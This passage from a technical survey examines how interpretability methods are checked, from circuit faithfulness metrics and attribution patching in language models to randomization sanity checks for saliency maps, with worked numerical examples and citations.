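Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a replacement model on the same principle in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features predict the outputs of a model's MLPs. When they replaced the MLP outputs of an 18-layer model with these predictions and added no error terms, the top next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. When they added error terms and fixed attention patterns and normalization divisors at their original values, all activations and outputs matched exactly. They note that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanisms, much as a tangent line touches a curve at one point and departs from it elsewhere.

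Testing the features requires an independent calculation. candle-mi's *Validation Scripts and Reference Data* describes such a test for a Rust interpretability library. A Python script applies the transcoder's formula to nine test vectors, and the library's results for Gemma-2 agree with the script's to within 0.000042. The formula sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds its own threshold. A library that used zero as the threshold for every feature would still pass the splicing check but could fail this comparison.

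### Full and empty circuits

When researchers patch the connections outside a circuit, the replacement may be the value from a different prompt (resampling), an average over many prompts (mean ablation) or zero. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

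Here $m$ is the difference between the scores of two answers, one correct for the original prompt and the other correct for the replacement prompt. The empty circuit $\varnothing$ has every component ablated. Substituting $M$ for $C$ gives 1, and substituting $\varnothing$ gives 0.

These endpoints hold by definition for any model and task, so they test the code and not the circuit. They also test little of the code if the same function computes all the terms. If that function skips every MLP by mistake, for example, the full graph still scores 1, because the mistake affects the numerator and the denominator alike. The tester should therefore take $m(M)$ from the unmodified model. With resampling, $m(\varnothing)$ should come from an ordinary run on the replacement prompt, because replacing every signal amounts to a full patch. With zero ablation of everything, including the initial vectors,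 the output must be the same for every prompt.

Even then, the ratio can't reveal a sign error in $m$, because multiplying $m$ by −1 leaves it unchanged.

A circuit between the empty circuit and the full model can have a faithfulness below 0 or above 1. For example, suppose the empty circuit has $m = -2$ and three attention heads add 4, 2 and −1, so the full model has $m = 3$.

| Heads in the circuit | $m$ | Faithfulness |
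|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0 |
| third only | −3 | −0.2 |
| first | 2 | 0.8 |
| first and second | 4 | 1.2 |
| all three | 3 | 1 |

The score of 1.2 is expected. The circuit leaves out the head that works against the correct answer, so the first two heads favour that answer more strongly than the full model does.

A circuit search must return the whole graph when pruning is switched off. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, removes a connection if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold. A threshold of zero should remove nothing, since the full graph starts with a divergence of zero and no removal can lower it. But rounding can make a computed divergence slightly negative, so a large negative threshold is safer. A very large positive threshold must return the empty graph. If a search ranks connections by score and keeps a chosen percentage, keeping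 100% returns the whole graph even if the scores are wrong.

An exact check of this kind mattered in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which converted a benchmark's known circuits from lists of components into sets of connections. Copying the connections in the benchmark's diagrams can lose part of the computation, because a component's output may reach later components through connections the diagrams don't show. In one task, the copied circuit had 30 connections, while the circuit that reproduced the original computation had 587.

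Geng and colleagues required the converted circuit to give the same outputs as the original under resampling, mean and zero ablation. For the ten circuits they used, the outputs agreed to within $8 \times 10^{-13}$. They excluded another task because its conversion remained unresolved. Checking only the full and empty graphs would not have revealed missing connections, because neither graph depends on which connections belong to the circuit.

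### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately requires one run of the model for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write the estimate for an activation $a$ as

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \big(a(x_{\text{clean}}) - a(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

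The clean prompt leads the model to the correct answer and the corrupted prompt usually doesn't. The formula multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output measure $f$ in the corrupted run.

A first-order estimate of a patch's effect multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation, so it is exact when the output is linear in the patched activation. If $f = 3a$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 3, both the true change and the estimate are 6. If $f = a^2$, the same patch changes the output by 8, but the gradient at $a = 1$ is 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$.

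The unembedding is linear in every transformer, so for a difference between two raw token scores, attribution patching of the normalized final vector must agree with ordinary patching. Checking this would expose swapped prompts or a missing position. As with integrated gradients on a linear model, the check would miss code that takes the gradient at the wrong point, which here means in the clean run. Testing the code on $a^2$ would expose that bug. If $a$ is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, the code would return 12 instead of 4.

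Just before the final normalization, the gradient-based estimate can be far off. Suppose the output is the second entry of a vector after division by its root mean square. Changing the vector from (1, 1) to (1, 7) raises the output from 1 to 7/5 = 1.4, an increase of 0.4. The gradient at (1, 1) is (−0.5, 0.5), so the estimated increase is 6 × 0.5 = 3. The estimate is much too large because it doesn't account for how the divisor grows over such a large step.

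More accurate estimates don't guarantee better circuits. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, ordinary patching of each connection gave the best circuits for GPT-2 on one task, but did much worse than attribution patching for Qwen-2.5 on the same task. Ordinary patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. Both methods also measure the effect of changing one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many together.

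### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

LayerNorm, GPT-2's normalization, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Researchers had suspected that it caused much of the error in attribution patching. Baroni and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalization step at a time, and retraining the model briefly after each replacement. GPT-2 small's prediction loss on one test set rose from 2.79 to 2.88, compared with 2.81 for a control model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm.

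They first compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect, which is the change in a token's score after subtracting the component from the final vector and normalizing again. With a fixed divisor $s$, the two must agree for a final vector $r$ and a component $c$:

$$\frac{r}{s} - \frac{r - c}{s} = \frac{c}{s}$$

| Model | Average error, relative to the direct effect |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 49% |
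| Control with extra training | 58% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, so it confirms the code but provides no new evidence about the model. It makes a coding mistake a less likely explanation for the 49% error, which is large enough to matter to anyone who reads direct logit attributions as the effects of removing attention heads.

Baroni and colleagues then tested attribution patching on 480 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to work badly, and measured improvement as the error in the control minus the error without LayerNorm. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so removing LayerNorm made no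 clear difference.

This result doesn't suggest a bug, because improvement was expected but not guaranteed. Even the last patch passed through a full layer, with nonlinear steps in its attention and MLP. Removing one nonlinear step can also make an estimate worse. For example, squaring a positive $a$ and then taking the square root returns $a$, so a first-order estimate is exact for the two steps together but wrong for squaring alone.

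Baroni and colleagues conclude that the other nonlinear steps probably limit the method. Their evidence comes from one small model and one task, so LayerNorm may matter more elsewhere.

### Edges in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use their replacement model to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation times its linear effect on the target. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors, so the edges into a feature must add up to its input before the activation function. A tester can check this sum for every feature in an unpruned graph, similar to the completeness check for attributions.

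An intervention can check a single edge. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and a linear effect of 1.5 on a target, so the edge weight is 3. The target's other inputs add up to 4, for a total of 7. If the tester flips the source to −2 and blocks every indirect route, the total must fall to 1. Checking only that the edge weights add up to the total would miss a swap between two source features' weights, but this intervention would reveal the swap if the weights differ.

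Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making these graphs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's design and three ways of intervening on features. Direct-effects patching suits checks of edge weights. Constrained patching prevents knock-on effects within a chosen range of layers, and iterative patching, the default, lets changes spread. Comparing edge weights with results from the default mode would show differences even if the code were correct.

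The library's pruning also has a simple case where the correct result is known. Users choose what share of the influence on the output to keep, and if they keep all of it, pruning must preserve every node and edge that has any influence.

Frozen interventions verify the graph's arithmetic, but they keep attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so they miss any effect that works by changing those patterns. In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention, but these interventions can't test that.

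Ameisen and colleagues use most of their interventions to validate their graphs. They multiply a group of features by −1 and compare the effects on later features and the output with those expected from the graph. In these interventions, MLPs after the patched layers can respond to the change, so the graph's edges don't determine the exact effects. The results were mostly consistent with the graphs.

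For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, though adding 6 and 6 in the ones place would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such matches.

### How ablation choices change faithfulness

The full graph scores 1 no matter how the rest of the model is ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the scores of real circuits depend heavily on the ablation. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

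Miller and colleagues used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small as their main example, keeping the circuit fixed and changing the test. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and the median was well over 100% in one version that closely matched the circuit's description. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit's specification, lowered the score. Resampling also gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.

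The order of averaging also mattered. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. A prompt on which the full model's score difference is near zero can dominate the average of percentages, and Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

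The choice of ablation can change what a circuit has to do. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the components that compute it. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information. Even in small models compiled from known programs, the correct set of connections depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend ablating connections if the circuit consists of connections, and describing the whole procedure.

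The order of averaging is still an issue. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent living things, calculates faithfulness for each pair of prompts, averages the results, and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. In the two-prompt example, the circuit would pass this threshold at 125% under one order of averaging and fail it at 67% under the other.

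### Circuit benchmarks since 2025

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark removes some of this freedom by fixing the replacement prompt for every test prompt. It also scores a method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, instead of just one. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

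The endpoint at 100% of the connections affects both measures. Even if a method's circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 50% of the connections, the full graph still scores 1. The benchmark draws a straight line between these two points, so the method gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. As a null check, Mueller and colleagues gave connections random scores, and the resulting circuits had CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75. A CPR of 0.26, which one method got on several tasks with Llama 3.1, is close to the score for finding nothing.

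Small circuits contribute little to these area scores. A method with a faithfulness of 0 at 2% of the connections and 1 from 5% upwards would have an excellent CMD of about 0.035. Yet small circuits are the easiest to understand, and they can perform badly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested IOI circuits with 5% of the connections in GPT-2. Circuits from a common attribution-patching method scored between −0.85 and 0.40 on the kind of prompt used to find them. A negative score means the circuit did worse than the empty circuit.

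High CPRs need careful reading too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a CPR of 3.20 for one attribution-patching method on Gemma-2's IOI task, which means the circuits' average faithfulness was more than three times the full model's. It lists a CMD of 0.04 for the same method and task. The two numbers can't both describe the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 would make the CMD at least 2.20.

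This is probably because one measure ranks connections by their signed scores and the other by absolute size. Ranking by signed scores leaves out connections that work against the correct answer, like the third head in the earlier example. A method can therefore improve its CPR by finding circuits that exaggerate the model's behaviour. In the shared task, combining four methods raised the CPR for GPT-2 on IOI from 1.85 to 2.43.

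Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components, because including them lowers faithfulness. This can happen, depending on the other components. If three heads add 4, −3 and 2, the first alone has a faithfulness of 1.33. Adding the harmful head next gives 0.33, while adding the other helpful head instead gives 2, which is further from 1.

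Researchers still use the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses CMD to compare a newer attribution method with older ones. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, adds other measures because a single faithfulness score can reverse the ranking of methods. It evaluates circuits in six ways, including whether a search finds similar circuits on different samples of data.

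Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two equally sized circuits is also the better one. They measured faithfulness by the KL divergence from the full model's output, and quality by how often a circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts (for one task, how often its answer was correct). On four tasks with pretrained models, the worse circuit scored as more faithful under resampling in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method that produced the circuits.

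Most of these mistakes were small. On average, the preferred circuit's rate of agreement with the model across prompts was only one or two percentage points lower. The choice of ablation again made a large difference. For circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing a known circuit for comparing years, the error rate was 4.4% under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, with an average drop in agreement of about 26 points in the wrongly ranked pairs.

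They attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which give a circuit inputs it would not receive in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones.

This supports their explanation, but the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so some of the successes may be due to luck. The broadest restorations also come close to a degenerate case. Restoring every signal outside a circuit makes any circuit reproduce the full model exactly, so the two circuits tie. Restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals is more informative because it leaves most of the ablation in place, and it corrected 60 of the 100 rankings.

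## Attribution maps on networks with random weights

The checks so far mostly compare a method's output with a value the tester worked out in advance. For an attribution map of a large image classifier, the only such value is usually the sum of the scores, and some popular methods, including Guided BackProp, don't guarantee even that. A tester can still check the map by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones. If the network can no longer recognise a bird but the map for a photograph of a bird stays the same, the map did not depend on what the network had learned.

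*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea. "Saliency map" is a common name for an attribution map of an image.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the model randomization test, the tester computes an attribution map for an image, replaces trained weights with random ones, and computes the map again for the same image. Adebayo and colleagues did this in three ways. They randomized all layers at once, randomized one layer while the others kept their trained weights, or randomized the layers one after another, starting from the output layer, until no trained weights remained. They call the third way cascading randomization.

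The data randomization test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the attribution maps of two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could only do this by memorizing, so it did no better than guessing on new images.

They randomized Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They measured similarity by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs, and by two measures designed for images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and the other measure compares the directions of edges. When they compared random noise with gradient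 maps of 50 photographs, all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

| Method | Weights randomized from the top | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| GradCAM (a coarse map from the last convolutional layer) | map changes | map becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline remains |
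| Guided BackProp | no change | most of the digit still scores positive |
| Guided GradCAM (the product of GradCAM and Guided BackProp) | no change | not discussed separately |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and GradCAM pass, while Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM fail. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray. Its Guided BackProp map was almost indistinguishable from the map of a network with completely random weights.

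The result for integrated gradients depends on the similarity measure. The rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but that of the absolute values stayed well above zero, and a person could still make out the bird in the absolute-value map. GradCAM's result is also less clear than it appears in the table, because on Inception v3 its SSIM was about as high as that of the two methods that failed.

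Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the maps of Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM identical even when the early layers were randomized. In correct code, the maps do change when those layers are randomized, although they still don't depend on the last layer. Setting every weight in the first layer to zero could have exposed the bug, because nothing can then pass back to the pixels and the map must be zero everywhere.

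### Edges and outlines without training

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues found that the detector's output closely resembled some of the attribution maps, especially those from Guided BackProp. They also showed that the plain gradient of an untrained layer can mark edges.

Their example is a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image. A rectifier then removes negative results, and the network adds up the rest. A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Suppose the filter adds each pixel to its left neighbour and subtracts its right neighbour, and the row continues in the same way on both sides:

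| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter result | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rectifier switches off at the one position with a negative result, which changes the gradient of the three pixels that feed into it. In the flat areas, all rectifiers are on and the gradient is uniform. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

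The outlines in gradient times input and integrated gradients have a simpler cause. Both methods multiply by the input (integrated gradients does so when its baseline is black), so black pixels score zero whatever the network does. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and the image is multiplied by two unrelated sets of normally distributed random numbers. The two products have a correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58 because the zeros are in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random vectors in place of gradients and found that the input's structure dominated, especially in images with many zeros.

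They also worked out the maps for a linear model, where random weights turn the gradient into white noise and integrated gradients into a noisy copy of the input. Their formula for integrated gradients contains a stray factor of one half. For the two-sensor model from the section on linear models, it would give (1.25, −1), which adds up to 0.25 instead of the output, 0.5. This error doesn't affect their argument, since rescaling a map doesn't change its pattern, but a completeness check would have revealed it.

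### How Guided BackProp recovers the image

In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient passes through a ReLU only if that unit was active in the forward pass. Guided BackProp also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a random convolutional network with enough filters, this extra step makes the map approximately equal to the input image, regardless of the class chosen.

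The proof follows a single image patch. The network compares the patch with many random filters, and the rectifiers keep only those with a positive match. These filters differ, but none points away from the patch, so their average points towards it. The layers above give each filter a weight that is as likely to be negative as positive. In the ordinary gradient, the positive and negative terms largely cancel and leave noise. Guided BackProp removes the negative terms, so the result is close to the average filter, which resembles the patch. Putting all the patches together gives back the image.

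For example, let the patch be (1, 0) and let the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with a weight of 1 from above and once with −1. The rectifiers switch off the two filters that start with −1. For the others, the gradient is

$$(1,1) - (1,1) + (1,-1) - (1,-1) = (0,0)$$

Guided BackProp keeps only the terms with positive weights, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the patch at twice its brightness. If the tester reversed the sign of every weight above the filters, the network's output would change sign, but Guided BackProp would still return (2, 0).

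The smaller the patch each filter covers, the fewer filters the network needs for their randomness to average out. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters reproduced a recognisable cat. A fully connected network, in which each unit takes the whole image as input, produced noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, it did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

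DeconvNet removes negative values during the backward pass but ignores which units were active in the forward pass. On its own, this produces noise in a random network. Many networks also contain max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small area. These values usually come from active units, so max-pooling selects much the same filters as a step that kept only active units would, and the image reappears in the attribution map.

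Trained networks recover less of the image. Their early filters respond to edges and similar patterns, and patches without them drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of the classifier VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. The Guided BackProp map lost more background with each trained convolutional layer, but hardly changed when they also loaded the trained weights of the final, fully connected layers. The map therefore depends on some of the weights, but hardly on those that turn the detected patterns into a choice of class. The maps also barely changed when a tiny alteration to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby, a kind of fur hat.

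On a linear model, where Guided BackProp is identical to the gradient, it would pass the randomization test easily.

### How positive shares lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and related methods. Basic LRP lets a unit pass negative shares of its relevance to its inputs. The $z^+$ rule divides the relevance only among the inputs that contributed positively, in proportion to their contributions, so no share is negative.

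Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other unit in that layer. The last layer determines where the relevance starts.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at unit 1 | All relevance starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 3 | (0.5625, 0.4375) | (0.4375, 0.5625) |
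| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

Each layer halves the difference between the two cases, and after ten layers the maps are almost equal. If the shares were 1.5 and −0.5 instead, the difference would double at each layer.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layer can then change only the map's scale or sign, and researchers usually normalize the scale away.

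The relevance in this example sums to 1 at every layer, so the method passes the conservation check even though the final map hardly depends on the class.

To measure the effect without changing the weights, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors and propagated these back through the network. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images. For nearly all the modified methods, two unrelated starting vectors converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Basic LRP and DeepLIFT were the exceptions, and one LRP variant that gives negative shares more weight converged less on VGG-16. The methods that converged also gave almost the same map for a randomly chosen class as for the correct one, with an SSIM close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

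DeepLIFT measures each unit's change from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT converged as well, as their theory predicts.

PatternAttribution converged too. It handles the two-sensor example correctly, but across many layers it loses most of the information about the class. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge, and their evidence comes from one set of learned patterns.

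If a picture contains only a cat, an attribution map that ignores the class will still mark the cat, so photographs with a single object can hide this defect. In a picture with a cat and a dog, one LRP variant gave almost identical maps for both classes.

### When the map should stay the same

Some changes to a network's weights should leave its attribution map unchanged, so the tests' premise that the map must change whenever the weights do is false if taken literally. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a rectifier and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's output the same for every image, so a method that explains what the network computes should return the same map.

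Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by −1 reverses the sign of the network's output, so everything that counted for a class now counts against it. The gradient and integrated gradients must then return the same maps with all signs reversed, so a researcher who displays absolute values sees no change. Adebayo and colleagues' result for integrated gradients partly reflects their use of absolute values. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients passes the randomization test when the signs are kept.

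Cascading randomization raises a further problem because it leaves the lower layers trained until the end. Binder and colleagues split the network into a trained lower part and a random upper part. If the lower part doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above it can respond either. A correct attribution method should then give the lake a score of zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar.

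Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a random layer receives two groups with the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution is larger only about 3% of the time. So the regions that dominated the map before randomization will often dominate it afterwards.

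Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed, as it should have given how little the output had changed.

The same reasoning applies to transformers, where the residual stream acts as a skip connection around every attention block and MLP. Randomizing one layer out of 48 replaces that layer's updates and disturbs those of later layers, but the initial vector and all earlier updates are still in the sum. A tester should measure how much the output changed before judging whether the attribution map changed too little.

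### How the task affects the result

Sometimes the attribution maps of a trained and a random network should highlight the same thing because the image contains nothing else. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise this objection to tests on MNIST, where each image is a single digit on a black background. They think it also applies to ImageNet, where the object is often alone and centred. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both the trained model and the images used to test it.

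They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, a rectangle or a circle might appear next to the digit, and they trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the shape. They also fine-tuned a network on pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. In each case, the trained network's Guided BackProp map differed visibly from that of a random network. For the photograph pairs, the trained network's map marked only the photograph that determined the label.

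These experiments show that Guided BackProp can reflect what a network has learned. They are compatible with the theory, because training on a new task can change the early filters that the map depends on. They also rely on visual inspection of example maps rather than similarity scores.

However, Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks. A stricter test would compare the maps for two classes from one trained network, as Nie and colleagues did with 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was far smaller for Guided BackProp than for the gradient. So Guided BackProp can help identify which patterns a network has learned to detect, but it is poor at explaining why the network chose one class over another.

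### Images and text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues compared an Inception image classifier with BERT, an early transformer language model that they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They randomized the weights of both models from the top layer down and used integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline.

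On images, the version without the multiplication looked random from the third randomized layer on, and its SSIM was almost half that of the full version. This supports the explanation that the outline comes from the input. On text, the cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero for both versions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that text differs because a word's score is the sum of the many entries of its vector, and positive and negative entries cancel.

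They conclude that the maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. But they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, and their appendix shows that the choice of measure affects the result. The signed rank correlation of the image maps also fell close to zero once the last layer was random, for both versions. By that measure, the image and text maps are similarly sensitive to randomization.

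Their results also show that a random network can be harder to explain correctly. For integrated gradients on ten images, infidelity, an error measure that generalizes the completeness check, rose from 2.8 for the trained network to about 12.7 million partway through the randomization. They think this is because random weights made the network's function less smooth, so the usual number of steps no longer approximated the integral well. Some of the change in the maps may therefore be numerical error, which a completeness check on both networks could reveal.

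### Noise and the repaired tests

A method can also pass because its maps are noisy. SSIM contains a factor that compares the patterns in two maps $A$ and $B$. Without its small constants, the factor is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Suppose a method ignores the network and always returns the same map with a variance of 1. The factor is then 1, and the method fails. Adding fresh noise with a variance of 3 to each map leaves the covariance at 1 but raises each variance to 4, so the factor falls to 2/8 = 0.25. A method that returned only noise would get the best possible result. Binder and colleagues conclude that the score can't separate the effect of randomization from the amount of noise in a map. The test therefore favours gradients of deep networks, which are noisy.

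This may help explain why randomization tests and blurring tests rank methods differently. On three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Blurring the patches chosen by Guided BackProp and several LRP variants lowered the network's confidence more than blurring those chosen by the gradient or integrated gradients, although Guided BackProp does worse under randomization. The blurring test also has a weakness, because blurring the edges of the only object in a picture should hurt the prediction even if the map that selected those edges ignores the class.

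*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs. One, the smooth version of the test, averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomizes layers from the bottom up so that no trained lower layers remain. Averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods considerably and hardly affected Guided BackProp. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This suggests that the noise averaging can remove accounts for a small part of the differences between methods.

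The efficient version no longer measures similarity. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\text{entropy after} - \text{entropy before}}{\text{entropy before}}$$

The map (0, 0, 0, 4) has three of its four scores in one bin, so its entropy is 0.56. If the random network's four scores fall in four different bins, the entropy is 1.39 and $q$ is about 1.5. A method that always returns noise has high entropy on both networks, so its $q$ is near zero and noise no longer helps it.

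But the histogram ignores where the scores are. If the map changes from (0, 0, 0, 4) to (4, 0, 0, 0), the highest score moves to a different pixel and $q$ is still 0. The efficient version also assumes that the map must become more complex, rather than only that it must change. This more specific assumption seems reasonable for images but does not follow from the definition of any attribution method.

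Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and data. No method's maps reached the entropy of a random map after full randomization, and none of the methods was consistently the best.

### A necessary condition without a number

A defender of the original tests can reply that much of this criticism concerns a use they were not intended for. Adebayo and colleagues offer them as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the randomization test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy. Among the critics, Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it, but they suspect the condition is too weak to separate most methods. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomization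 has any effect, but they object to using it to rank the methods that pass.

This reply answers the complaint about rankings but not the one about false failures. A necessary condition must never reject a correct method, yet integrated gradients looked doubtful mainly because of the absolute values and the multiplication by the input. The case against Guided BackProp and the $z^+$ rule is stronger because it doesn't rest on similarity scores alone. Theory explains why they lose information about the later layers, and they also give nearly the same map for different classes of an unchanged network.

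An exact check would settle such disputes more easily, because the random-weights test only requires the map to change. If the similarity between the old and new maps falls from 1 to 0.3, we can't tell from the method's definition whether it should have fallen to 0 or only to 0.5. A tester can get a definite answer by choosing the new weights instead of randomizing them. Reversing the signs of the last layer must turn a gradient map into its exact negative. If the last-layer weights and biases for "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the new map for "cat" must equal the old map for "dog". Every correctly implemented method passes this swap test, so it tests only the implementation.

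Developers can also design a method to pass the randomization checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP by comparing the gradients for all labels instead of using only the chosen label's gradient. The modified methods pass, but the paper describes their maps only as "possibly" better. It also calls for subtler checks that disrupt the network less.

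Recent work still uses the test as a yes-or-no check. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes the insensitivity of modified backpropagation methods as established and proposes a single theory to explain it, arguing that earlier theories mostly explained one behaviour at a time. In their 2026 checklist, Sarpong and Commey attribute failures on the test to modified backpropagation rules and give Guided BackProp as the example. Neither use depends on ranking methods by similarity, the practice Binder and colleagues criticised most.

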